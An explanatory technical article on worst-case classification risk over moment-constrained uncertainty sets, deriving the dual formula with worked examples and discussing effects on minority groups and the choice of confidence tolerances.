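# Worst-case classification risk over moment-constrained uncertainty sets: the dual formula and its effect on minority groups

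## Average error, small groups and sets of plausible distributions

A classifier is a rule that assigns labels to instances, such as marking loan applicants as likely or unlikely to repay. In supervised learning, developers fit the rule to examples whose labels they already know, normally by choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on those examples. Such a rule can still do badly on a small group of people, because a small group contributes little to the average. Robust risk minimisation, often called distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average with a worst case. Developers specify a set of probability distributions that could plausibly describe the population, then look for the rule with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution in the set.

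*Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) uses a set of every distribution under which the average values of certain features are close to their averages in the data. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to fairness. It rewrites the worst case over the set as a minimisation problem, called the dual, and uses that formula to argue that the method focuses on people who differ from the general population and on whom the classifier has a high loss. According to the paper, these people usually belong to minority groups. How much of this follows from the formula depends on what the set contains.

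### Loss, risk and average-loss training

An instance x, such as the recorded details of a loan applicant, has a label y. A randomised classifier h gives each possible label a probability h(y|x) and draws its answer from those probabilities. A deterministic classifier gives one label probability 1. A loss is a number that scores the answer against the true label. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its expected value for a randomised classifier is the probability of error, 1 − h(y|x). The risk of a classifier under a distribution p of instances and labels is its expected loss when cases are drawn from p. Under the distribution p* that actually generates the cases, the risk with the 0-1 loss is the long-run error rate.

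Developers don't know p*. They have n labelled examples, and average-loss training (empirical risk minimisation) treats these as the whole population, choosing the classifier with the lowest mean loss on them. Mazuelas and colleagues note that minimising the 0-1 loss is often NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method for it is known. Developers therefore usually train on a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise, such as the log-loss, −log h(y|x).

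The 0-1 loss and the log-loss differ most on examples the classifier gets badly wrong. If a classifier gives the true label probability 0.5, the 0-1 loss is 0.5 and the log-loss is 0.69. If it gives the true label probability 0.001, the 0-1 loss is 0.999 and the log-loss is 6.9. That second example adds as much to the total log-loss as about 65 examples whose true labels were given probability 0.9. Barrainkua and colleagues think this steep rise in the log-loss is partly why earlier robust methods are sensitive to outliers, and it is one reason they prefer to use the 0-1 loss itself.

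### Group risk and worst-group accuracy

A classifier's group risk is its expected loss among the members of one group. Its overall risk is the average of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share of the population.

If 90% of a population faces a 5% error rate and the other 10% faces a 40% error rate, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 8.5%. Among 1,000 people, that is 85 errors, 40 of which are among the 100 people in the small group. Someone who sees only the overall rate cannot tell this population from one in which everyone faces an 8.5% error rate.

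Suppose the developers could replace the classifier behind these numbers, rule A, with rule B, which errs on 6% of the large group and 32% of the small one. Rule B's average error is 0.054 + 0.032 = 8.6%, slightly higher than rule A's, so training to minimize average loss would favor rule A. One point of error in the large group counts as much as nine points in the small group, and rule B lowers the small group's error by only eight. Such trade-offs arise when one rule has to classify groups with different patterns. Barrainkua and colleagues built an artificial population with the same 90/10 split, in which a simple boundary on one measurement is enough to separate the labels in the majority, while the minority needs two measurements.

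Researchers usually report a classifier's average accuracy alongside its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured both for neural networks trained to minimize average loss on three datasets. They formed one group for each combination of the label and an attribute that tends to accompany it, such as the background behind a bird.

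| Dataset and task | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with a negation word) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

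These networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the worst group, so the gap appeared only on new examples. The trade-off between rule A and rule B appeared when Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the networks from memorising. On Waterbirds, the network then reached 97.6% accuracy on the training data as a whole and 35.7% on its worst group. Large gaps persist in recent work. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, reports that one model reached 92.34% accuracy overall on the UTKFace dataset and 65.91% in the worst subgroup.

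An initial gap between groups can also widen. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a service that retrains on its own users, starting with two groups of equal size and similar, high accuracy. Users left at a rate equal to the error rate they experienced. One group became slightly smaller by chance, and average-loss training then moved the boundary in favour of the other. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

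Splitting a group in two can never raise worst-group accuracy, because the group's accuracy is an average over the two halves and at least one half must have accuracy at or below that average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same point about adding groups in general and warns that the measure becomes unreliable when groups are small. For example, if twenty groups of 25 test cases each had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be near 65% by chance alone.

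In Barrainkua and colleagues' results on the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people, worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the choice of groups. Ordinary logistic regression had an average accuracy of 72.7%. Its worst-group accuracy was 54.7% when they grouped people by a combination of gender and marital status, 58.4% by age, and 12.5% when they crossed the two groupings. The last figure had a standard deviation of 15.8 points over ten random splits of the data.

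### Choosing a classifier against the worst distribution

Developers who know the group of every training example can minimize the highest group risk directly. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) did this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, considering only classifiers that could not be improved for one group without harming another. Their method needs group labels only during training. Sagawa and colleagues put the same aim in terms of distributions. Their uncertainty set, the distributions on which the classifier must perform well, contains every mixture of the groups. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst-case risk over the set equals the highest group risk, which is reached when the mixture consists of the worst group alone.

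For a general uncertainty set U, the worst-case risk of a classifier is the largest risk it has under any member of U. Robust risk minimisation looks for the classifier that makes this number smallest:

min over h of max over p in U of E_p[loss of h at (x, y)]

One can read the expression as a game. The developers choose a classifier, and then an adversary, which stands for the maximisation, picks the distribution in U under which that classifier performs worst. Doing well under one distribution in U therefore does not make up for doing badly under another.

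Suppose U contains the populations in which the small group's share lies between 5% and 30%, with the error rates inside each group unchanged. The worst case for both rules is a share of 30%. The risk is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5% for rule A and 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 32% = 13.8% for rule B. Rule B has the lower worst-case risk, although its average error on the original population was slightly higher.

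I defined that set using the groups, but the min-max expression does not include them, which makes it appealing when nobody knows who belongs to which group.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that speech recognisers and translation services often do not ask for demographic details, and that it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, people may also withhold the information, and collecting it is illegal or unethical in some applications. Deleting the sensitive column from the data is not enough to protect a group, because other columns correlate with it. With a suitable uncertainty set, developers can guard against populations in which some group makes up a larger share, without having to name the group. Whether a group benefits depends on the set. It gains if the set contains distributions that put more weight on people like its members,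 and if the classifier does worst under those distributions.

The uncertainty set U can be too small or too large to be useful. Mazuelas and colleagues observe that average-loss training is the special case in which U contains only the distribution of the training data. If U contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on one instance with a label that a given deterministic classifier does not assign to it. Every deterministic classifier then has worst-case risk 1, so the criterion cannot rank them.

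### The moment set

Mazuelas and colleagues, and Barrainkua and colleagues after them, describe plausible distributions by their averages. A feature mapping Φ(x, y) is a function that turns an instance and a label into a vector of m numbers. The mean vector τ is the average of Φ over the training data:

τ = (1/n) × [Φ(x₁, y₁) + … + Φ(xₙ, yₙ)]

The moment set contains every distribution whose expected features lie within λ of τ, component by component:

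U = {p : |E_p Φ − τ| ≤ λ}

Sample averages rarely equal the true ones, so the confidence vector λ holds an allowed deviation for each feature average, in practice a multiple λ0 of that average's standard error. If λ is large enough for p* to lie in the set, a classifier's worst-case risk is an upper bound on its true risk. Mazuelas and colleagues call the rule with the lowest worst-case risk over such a set a minimax risk classifier.

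Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans. The 80% of borrowers who repaid had an average income of 50 thousand, and the 20% who defaulted had an average income of 30 thousand. Let Φ consist of four numbers: 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise; the borrower's income in thousands if the loan was repaid and 0 otherwise; and the same pair for default. A borrower who earned 35 thousand and repaid has Φ = (1, 35, 0, 0). The averages are τ = (0.8, 40, 0.2, 6), since 0.8 × 50 = 40 and 0.2 × 30 = 6. With λ = (0.02, 1, 0.02, 1), the moment set holds every distribution in which 78% to 82% of borrowers repay, the second average lies between 39 and 41, and the fourth lies between 5 and 7.

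This set includes a population in which every repayer earns exactly 50 thousand and every defaulter exactly 30 thousand, even if nobody in the bank's records earns either amount.

Even when the average income of each group is fixed, a simple rule can have a high error rate. Suppose the rule predicts repayment for incomes of 40 thousand or more, incomes range from 0 to 200 thousand, and λ is zero, which gives the tightest possible set. The adversary increases error by moving repayers below 40 thousand and defaulters to 40 thousand or above. Placing 93.75% of repayers just below 40 thousand and the remaining 6.25% at 200 thousand keeps their average at 50 thousand. Placing three quarters of defaulters at 40 thousand and the rest at zero keeps their average at 30 thousand. The rule then misclassifies 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 90% of borrowers.

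Predicting that everybody repays gives a 20% error rate under every distribution in this set, and no rule can guarantee a lower one. In one of these distributions, all the defaulters and a quarter of the repayers have an income of exactly 30 thousand. These two groups each make up 20% of all borrowers, so any prediction at that income misclassifies 20% of all borrowers. A minimax risk classifier for these four features can therefore ignore income.

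Better features solve this problem. If the bank adds, for each label, an indicator of whether income reaches 40 thousand, the new averages determine the share of borrowers who earn at least that much and default, and the share who earn less and repay. The threshold rule then has the same error rate under every distribution in the set as in the data, within the tolerance set by λ. Mazuelas and colleagues list such threshold indicators among the common choices of features, along with the last layers of a neural network. Barrainkua and colleagues use sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs.

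### Instances that nobody has observed

Many robust methods use a reweighting set, whose members only change the weights of the observed data points. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow only distributions that give zero probability to anything with zero probability under the data distribution. For a finite sample, this leaves only the observed points. Hashimoto and colleagues impose the same condition. In the bank's case, a reweighting set could include a population with a larger share of the recorded low-income repayers, but not one with a repayer whose income is missing from the records. Barrainkua and colleagues consider it an advantage that the moment set also includes distributions with unobserved points, since the people a classifier fails in use may not resemble anyone in the training data.

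Some earlier methods also used the 0-1 loss and constrained feature averages, but they required the instances to follow the sample distribution exactly. Their sets of distributions cannot contain p* when p* can produce instances outside the sample, so the worst-case risk is not an upper bound on the true risk. Mazuelas and colleagues show that these methods amount to average-loss training with a special surrogate loss and a penalty on the parameters.

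The wider reach can bring in unrealistic worst cases, as the 90% figure for the threshold rule suggests. Sagawa and colleagues warn that general uncertainty sets can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to worst cases that would never occur. The extra reach can also be lost in computation. Barrainkua and colleagues, for example, search only over weights on the observed data points when they calculate the highest error a group could suffer over the moment set.

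### Why the features must involve the label

All the features in the bank's mapping depend on whether the borrower repaid. Suppose instead that Φ depended only on x and recorded, say, income and age. The constraints would then limit which instances occur but not their labels. The adversary could keep the instances as they are in the data, so that E_p Φ = τ and the distribution lies in the set for every λ, including zero. It could then give each instance a label that the classifier gets wrong. Any deterministic classifier would therefore have a worst-case risk of 1, however well it was fitted.

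Randomising the classifier lowers the worst-case risk only a little. The adversary gives each instance the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. With K possible labels, that probability is at most 1/K, so the worst-case risk is at least 1 − 1/K. Uniform guessing attains this bound, so with two labels no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than a coin toss.

Features that involve the label prevent this. In the bank's mapping, relabelling a borrower moves the borrower's numbers from the repayment pair to the default pair and shifts the averages of both. If the adversary swapped every label, the averages would go from (0.8, 40, 0.2, 6) to (0.2, 6, 0.8, 40), a much larger change than any reasonable λ allows.

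The usual way to build such a mapping starts from D numbers Ψ(x) that describe only the instance. Φ(x, y) has one block of D places for each of the K labels, which gives m = K × D features. It contains Ψ(x) in the block for y and zeros elsewhere. The bank's mapping is the case K = 2 and D = 2, with Ψ(x) = (1, income). Each entry of τ is then the share of one class multiplied by the average of one feature within that class, and the adversary can relabel instances only as long as each of these products stays within λ of its value in τ. As in the bank example, Barrainkua and colleagues leave group membership out of Ψ, so their constraints apply to each class as a whole and not separately to a minority within it.

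## How the worst case over the set becomes a minimisation

For a fixed classifier, let L(x, y) be its loss on instance x when the true label is y. Its worst-case risk is the largest value of E_p L among the distributions p in the moment set. A direct search for that value has to choose a probability for every possible labelled instance, and there can be a great many. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) uses handwritten digits as an example. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with 1,889 digits.

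Duality replaces this search with a minimisation over m numbers, one for each feature average:

max over p in U of E_p[L(x, y)] = min over μ of { λᵀ|μ| + max over (x, y) of [L(x, y) + μᵀ(Φ(x, y) − τ)] }

The vector μ contains the Lagrange multipliers, which can be positive or negative. |μ| is μ with the minus signs removed, and λᵀ|μ| is the sum λ₁|μ₁| + … + λₘ|μₘ|. The square bracket contains the loss at a single labelled instance plus an adjustment that depends on how far that instance's features lie from their averages in the data. The right-hand side contains no probabilities. The loss enters only as one fixed number for each labelled instance, so the formula covers the 0-1 loss, the log-loss or any other.

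### Three kinds of case

A very small example, with three possible kinds of labelled instance described by one feature, shows what the formula has to reproduce.

| Kind | Feature | Loss | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |

The average feature is τ = 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.3, and the average loss is 0.15. With λ = 0.1, the moment set contains every distribution over A, B and C with an average feature between 0.2 and 0.4.

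A has no loss, so the adversary moves probability from A to B or C. Either move adds the same amount to the risk, but moving 0.01 of the probability to B raises the average feature by 0.01, while moving it to C raises the average by 0.04. The average cannot exceed 0.4, so the adversary can add more loss by using B. The worst-case distribution puts 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and nothing on C, which made up a twentieth of the data and has the most unusual feature value. The risk is 0.4.

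No distribution in the set does worse. In every row of the table, the loss is no larger than the feature (0 against 0, 1 against 1, and 1 against 4). The expected loss under any distribution is therefore at most the expected feature, which is at most 0.4 inside the set. This proof requires only one comparison for each kind of case, with no search through distributions. Duality extends it to many features by finding a weighted combination of them, plus a constant, that is never below the loss. The limits on the features' averages then cap the expected value of that combination, and so the expected loss.

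### One price for each feature

Each component of the condition |E_p Φ − τ| ≤ λ contains two constraints, an upper limit and a lower limit:

E_p Φᵢ ≤ τᵢ + λᵢ and E_p Φᵢ ≥ τᵢ − λᵢ

Attach a non-negative number αᵢ to the upper limit and another, βᵢ, to the lower limit. For any p in the set, both τᵢ + λᵢ − E_p Φᵢ and E_p Φᵢ − τᵢ + λᵢ are at least zero, because they measure the room left under each limit. Adding non-negative multiples of them to the expected loss cannot make it smaller:

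E_p L ≤ E_p L + αᵀ(τ + λ − E_p Φ) + βᵀ(E_p Φ − τ + λ)

In the new terms, λ appears with the sum α + β, and Φ − τ appears with the difference β − α:

E_p L ≤ λᵀ(α + β) + E_p[L + (β − α)ᵀ(Φ − τ)]

An average never exceeds the largest of the values that go into it. The expectation on the right is therefore at most the largest value of its bracket over all labelled instances, and p disappears from the bound:

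E_p L ≤ λᵀ(α + β) + max over (x, y) of [L + (β − α)ᵀ(Φ − τ)]

Let μ = β − α. The maximum depends on the two multipliers only through μ, while the first term depends on their sum, so for a given μ the best bound comes from the smallest possible sum. If αᵢ = 5 and βᵢ = 3, then μᵢ = −2 and the sum is 8. Subtracting 3 from both leaves μᵢ unchanged and reduces the sum to 2. The reduction must stop when one multiplier reaches zero, where the sum is |μᵢ|, and this gives the absolute value in the formula. Unless λᵢ is zero, a feature average cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once, so at most one limit can constrain the adversary, and one signed multiplier is enough to describe both.

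Every choice of μ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Some of these bounds are poor. For example, setting μ = 0 ignores the constraints and gives the largest possible loss. Minimising over μ gives the best of these bounds. The function to minimise is convex, because it adds weighted absolute values to a maximum of functions that are linear in μ, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

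In the example, the best price is μ = −1:

| Kind | Feature − τ | Loss | Loss + μ × (feature − τ) | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.7 | 1 | −2.7 | 0 |

The largest value in the fourth column is 0.3, and λ|μ| adds 0.1, so the bound is 0.4. This equals the risk of the distribution found directly, so no other μ gives a lower bound and no distribution in the set has a higher risk. For example, μ = −0.5 gives a bound of 0.7, because the value for B rises to 0.65 and λ|μ| is 0.05. Setting μ = −2 gives 0.8, because the value for A rises to 0.6 and λ|μ| is 0.2.

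Mazuelas and colleagues prove the formula for the 0-1 loss as the upper half of their Theorem 5. Replacing L(x, y) with 1 − h(y|x) and moving the terms that do not depend on x and y out of the maximum gives their version:

1 − τᵀμ + max over (x, y) of [Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − h(y|x)] + λᵀ|μ|

Their proof finds the smallest expected value of an arbitrary function of x and y over the set, again with two non-negative multipliers for each feature. Changing signs at the end gives the largest expected loss. Since the function is arbitrary, the proof also covers other losses, and Barrainkua and colleagues write out the general version in Appendix A of their paper.

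The lower half of Theorem 5 gives the smallest risk over the set by the same reasoning, with the loss bounded from below instead of above. In the example, the loss is never below a quarter of the feature (the losses are 0, 1 and 1, and a quarter of the feature is 0, 0.25 and 1). The expected feature is at least 0.2, so the risk is at least 0.05. The distribution that puts 0.05 on C and the rest on A has exactly this risk. A classifier with an average loss of 0.15 on the data can therefore have any risk from 0.05 to 0.4 across the set.

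### A plane above every loss

The formula also has a picture. Plot each labelled instance as a point whose horizontal position is its feature vector and whose height is its loss. In the example, A sits at position 0 and height 0, B at position 1 and height 1, and C at position 4 and height 1. For a given μ, let ν be the largest value of L + μᵀΦ over all labelled instances. Then every labelled instance satisfies

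L(x, y) ≤ ν − μᵀΦ(x, y)

The right-hand side is the height of a plane over feature space, or of a line if there is only one feature. It is the lowest plane with that slope that lies on or above every point.

The expected loss under p is at most the average height of the plane over the points that p uses. Because the plane is flat, that average is its height at E_p Φ, which can be anywhere in a box that reaches λ to either side of τ in each direction. The plane has height ν − μᵀτ at the centre of the box and rises by a further λᵀ|μ| to its highest corner. The dual formula minimises the sum of these two terms over μ, which means finding, among all planes that lie on or above every loss, the one whose highest point over the box is as low as possible. In the example, this is the line whose height equals the feature. It passes through A and B, runs 3 units above C, and reaches 0.4 at the right-hand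 end of the interval from 0.2 to 0.4.

The worst-case distribution p puts probability only on points where the loss touches the plane, because any point below the plane would pull the expected loss below the height at the highest corner. The feature averages under p must also sit at that corner, which means at the upper limit for every feature with a negative multiplier and at the lower limit for every feature with a positive one. In the example, C would need a loss of 4 to touch the line. The 0-1 loss is at most 1, but the log-loss reaches 4 when a classifier gives the true label a probability of about 1.8%.

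There is always a worst-case distribution on at most m + 1 points. If a worst-case distribution uses more, we can shift probability among its points while keeping the total and all m feature averages fixed, since these are only m + 1 linear conditions on a larger number of changes. The shift can't change the expected loss, because moving probability in one direction or the other would then raise it, and the distribution is already the worst. We can therefore continue the shift until one point has no probability left, and repeat the argument until at most m + 1 points remain. The example has one feature and uses two points. The limit matters less in practice. Barrainkua and colleagues settled on 600 Fourier features, which means at least 1,200 constrained averages when there are two labels, more than the number of people in the German Credit data.

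The bank's threshold rule, which predicts repayment for incomes of 40 thousand or more, is an example with several features. As before, λ = 0 and incomes range from 0 to 200 thousand. The four features treat repayers and defaulters separately, so the plane amounts to two lines over income, one for each label. A repayer has loss 1 below 40 thousand and loss 0 from there on. The best line for repayers falls from 1 at 40 thousand to 0 at 200 thousand, and is 0.9375 at their average income of 50 thousand. A defaulter has loss 0 below 40 thousand and loss 1 from there on. The best line for defaulters rises from 0 at an income of zero to 1 at 40 thousand, and is 0.75 at their average income of 30 thousand. Weighting the two heights by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a worst-case risk of 90%.

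The two lines prove that no distribution in the set has an error rate above 90%. They touch the losses at the same four incomes where the adversary placed the borrowers earlier. Four features would allow a worst case with five points, but the bank's needs only four because every borrower either repays or defaults, so fixing the shares of both also fixes the total probability.

The slopes of the lines are the entries of μ for the income features, 0.00625 for repayers and −0.025 for defaulters. The entry for the share of repayers is −1.25. The bank's tolerance is 0.02 on each share and 1 on each income average, so the term λᵀ|μ| adds 0.025 for the share of repayers, 0.00625 for their income and 0.025 for the defaulters' income. This raises the worst case from 90% to 95.6%.

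### When the bound is exact

The derivation shows that the dual value is never below the worst-case risk, but proving equality needs a further argument. If only finitely many labelled instances can occur and every loss is finite, the worst-case problem is a linear program, because it maximises a linear function of the probabilities under linear constraints. If the set is also not empty, the duality theorem for linear programs gives equality, and both the maximum and the minimum exist. The set is never empty when τ is the average over the training data, because the distribution of the data satisfies every constraint. It could be empty if τ and λ came from another source, such as separate estimates that no single distribution can match.

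Mazuelas and colleagues assume finitely many instances, and add in a footnote that this loses nothing in practice because computers store numbers with finite precision. Barrainkua and colleagues let an instance be any vector of real numbers, and then the equality can fail, even with a single feature that takes values from 0 to 1. Let the loss be 0 when the feature is exactly 0 and 1 whenever it is positive, and let τ and λ both be zero, so that the feature must average zero. Since the feature is never negative, it must always be zero, and every distribution in the set has risk 0. But a line that lies on or above every loss must have height at least 1 at every positive value of the feature. Because a line is continuous, its height at zero must also be at least 1, so the dual value is 1.

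The gap closes if the feature has only three decimal places. The smallest positive value is then 0.001, and a steep line can rise from 0 to 1 over that distance, which corresponds to a dual variable of −1,000. The gap also closes if λ is positive, however small, because the adversary can then put all the probability on a tiny positive feature value, making the actual risk 1.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), gives the general theorem. The dual is always an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and it is exact if two conditions hold. The first is that the expected loss is never minus infinity, which is true of any loss that cannot be negative. The second is that the permitted averages form a closed, bounded and convex set that is not confined to the edge of the set of averages that distributions can produce. The example with the gap fails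 the second condition, because distributions can produce any average from 0 to 1 and the only permitted average is the end point 0.

Kuhn and colleagues also point out that conditions requiring some room inside the constraints can replace the assumption that the permitted averages are bounded. A positive λ for every feature provides that room, because the averages in the data then lie strictly inside their limits. A feature that never varies in the data has no such room, because λᵢ is a multiple of the standard error of the feature's average, which is zero. For example, an indicator for income above a threshold that nobody in the training data reached has both τᵢ and λᵢ equal to zero, as in the example with the gap.

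Even when the two sides are equal, there may be no distribution that attains the worst case. In the bank example, the adversary can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to 90% but cannot reach it, because the rule correctly classifies a repayer who earns exactly 40 thousand.

The inner maximum in the dual still runs over the large number of labelled instances. In most of their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues take it over the training instances only. The plane then has to lie above fewer points and can be lower, so the computed value can fall short of the worst-case risk over the full set. To test the effect, they estimated τ and λ from 500 training examples of two datasets, Adult (48,842 instances) and Pulsar (17,898). They then trained their classifiers with random subsets of the instances in the maximum, and the results quickly approached those from the whole dataset as the subsets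 grew. This is reassuring about using a sample, though even the whole dataset may not include every possible instance.

### From Markov's inequality to classifiers

The line for the defaulters is an instance of Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with mean M reaches a level t with probability at most M/t. Here the bound is 30/40 = 0.75. Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Tight Bounds for a Class of Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Risk Measures*, trace the problem of bounding a probability or an expected value from a few known averages back to work by Chebyshev in 1874 and Markov in 1884.

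Kuhn and colleagues report that Herbert Scarf is usually credited with the idea of using such worst cases to make decisions. In 1958 he studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Singh and Zhang give a formula for the largest expected shortfall in this setting. With a mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a stock of 115, it is 5 units. The worst-case demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives the required mean and variance.

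The features are demand d and its square, so a plane over feature space is a parabola in d. The best parabola is (d − 90)²/100, which lies on or above the shortfall everywhere and touches it only at 90 and 140. Its average is (20² + 10²)/100 = 5 for every distribution with the given mean and variance.

According to Singh and Zhang, Keiiti Isii in 1960 and, independently, Samuel Karlin used duality to show that some Chebyshev-type inequalities for a single variable are the best possible. Isii extended the result to several variables in 1962. His theorem requires the known averages to lie in the interior of the set of averages that can occur, which is closely related to the condition in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues.

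In 2004, Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid connected this work to decisions in general. For any loss, they defined the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss any decision can achieve under it. Under suitable conditions, the largest entropy in a set of distributions equals the lowest worst-case loss, a result about the choice of classifier as well as the distribution. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez applied this theory to classification, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature average. They keep the sum of the two multipliers as a separate variable and require it to be at least μᵢ and at least −μᵢ. The objective includes this sum multiplied by half the distance between the limits, so minimisation reduces the sum to |μᵢ|, the same absolute value as before.

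### The sign of the price

Barrainkua and colleagues describe the inner maximum of L + μᵀ(Φ − τ) as finding a point with high loss that is far from the average features in the direction of the best μ. This description is correct, but the direction is easy to overlook. A badly classified and unusual instance does not necessarily score highest, because the second term increases only with distance in the direction of μ.

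In the example, the best μ is −1, so the adjustment favours smaller feature values. B and C both have loss 1. B lies above the average and has an adjustment of −0.7, while C lies furthest from the average and has an adjustment of −3.7. Only A, the most common kind, has a positive adjustment, and the classifier gets it right. The formula penalises B and C for their distance from the average, and the penalty on C is so large that the worst-case distribution gives it no probability.

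The same trade-off holds at the best μ for any number of features. Every point with positive probability in the worst case touches the plane, so the loss plus the adjustment is the same at each of them. If one of these points has a higher loss than another, its adjustment is lower by the same amount. In the example, the sum is 0 + 0.3 at A and 1 − 0.7 at B.

The average adjustment also has a fixed sign. Wherever a multiplier in μ is nonzero, the worst-case distribution puts the feature average at the limit for that multiplier. The expected value of μᵀ(Φ − τ) under that distribution is therefore −λᵀ|μ|, which is never positive. For A and B it is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1.

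The sign of the multiplier varies by feature. In the bank example, the multiplier on the repayers' income feature is positive, which counts against repayers with low incomes, and the multiplier on the defaulters' income feature is negative, which counts against defaulters with high incomes. The worst case can still put a lot of probability on unusual borrowers whom the rule misclassifies, but only if the loss they add is enough to justify how much of the allowed deviation in the averages they use up. This condition decides whether the worst case reaches a minority group.

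## The confidence parameter and the size of the set

The loss the adversary can add depends on how much deviation λ allows from each average. The tolerances in the bank example were illustrative. In practice, developers calculate λ from the training data, and the two usual methods produce sets of very different sizes.

### Intervals for the feature averages

A confidence interval is a range around a sample average that contains the true average in a stated proportion of samples, such as 95%. Mazuelas and colleagues set λ to the half-widths of m such intervals. If all m intervals simultaneously contain their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ, then p* satisfies every constraint, and so lies in the moment set, with at least that probability. The upper bound on a classifier's true risk then holds with the same confidence.

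The probability is over random draws of the sample. If 100 banks each drew 1,000 records from the same population and set λ at the 95% level, about 95 or more of their sets would contain p*. The confidence level covers only sampling error. If a bank starts lending in a new region, its intervals don't measure how far the averages there differ from the old ones, and collecting more records in the old region narrows the set without accounting for that difference. Mazuelas and colleagues assume that the records are independent draws from p*, and suggest other estimates of the averages when the training data and the cases in use have different distributions.

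Their Theorem 4 gives a λ with guaranteed coverage, on the condition that every feature lies between −C and C and that developers choose the features before they see the data:

λᵢ = C × √(2 log(2m/δ) / n)

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent numbers between −C and C differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/(2C²)). The probability that at least one of m such averages differs by more than t is at most m times this bound. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

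With two labels and 1,000 features of the instance bounded by 1, there are 2,000 averages. For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, 2m/δ is 80,000, its natural logarithm is 11.3, and λ = √(22.6/1,000) ≈ 0.15. Covering a single average would need λ ≈ 0.086, so covering 2,000 of them less than doubles the width. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only increases λ to 0.16. More data narrows the intervals slowly, since halving λ takes four times as many records.

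A tolerance of 0.15 is large for the bank, because around a default share of 20% it allows anything from 5% to 35%. Suppose the features include an indicator for each of the threshold rule's two types of error, defaulters who earn 40 thousand or more and repayers who earn less. The average of each indicator can rise by 0.15, so the rule's guarantee can be up to 30 percentage points above its error rate in the data.

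Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a feature, so it gives the same λ to a feature that hardly varies as to one that varies a lot. Theorem 4 offers a second formula that uses the sample variance vᵢ:

λᵢ = 2C × √(2vᵢ log(4m/δ) / n) + 14C log(4m/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With the same numbers as before, this gives 0.087 for a feature with variance 0.01 and 0.21 for one with variance 0.25, so only the low-variance feature sees an improvement. The last term contributes 0.056 whatever the variance. Neither formula applies when developers pick features after looking at the data, such as income thresholds found by a decision tree. A third version covers this case by replacing the number of features with a measure of how flexible the family of candidate features is.

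### Why developers use much smaller values for learning

In their own experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues mostly use

λᵢ = λ0 × √(vᵢ/n), with λ0 = 0.3.

For a feature with variance 0.25 and 1,000 examples, the standard error √(vᵢ/n) is 0.0158, so λ is about 0.005, roughly one-thirtieth of the 0.15 from Theorem 4.

An interval that extends 0.3 standard errors either side of the sample average contains the true average in only about 24% of samples, and p* lies in the set only if every interval contains its true average. If the errors of ten averages were independent, all ten intervals would do so in about one sample in two million. Real features are correlated, which raises the chance, but with hundreds of features p* almost certainly lies outside the set. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, a λ0 of about 4.2 is enough to cover all the true averages of 2,000 features with 95%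 confidence.

Later papers treat λ0 in different ways. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) sets λ to one standard error, so the interval for any single average contains the true value in about 68% of samples. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) multiplies λ0 by the standard deviation without dividing by √n, so its values are on a different scale. With 1,000 examples, 0.3 standard errors corresponds to a λ0 of 0.0095 on that scale. This paper calls λ0 a regularization parameter, meaning a setting that limits how closely a classifier follows its training data.

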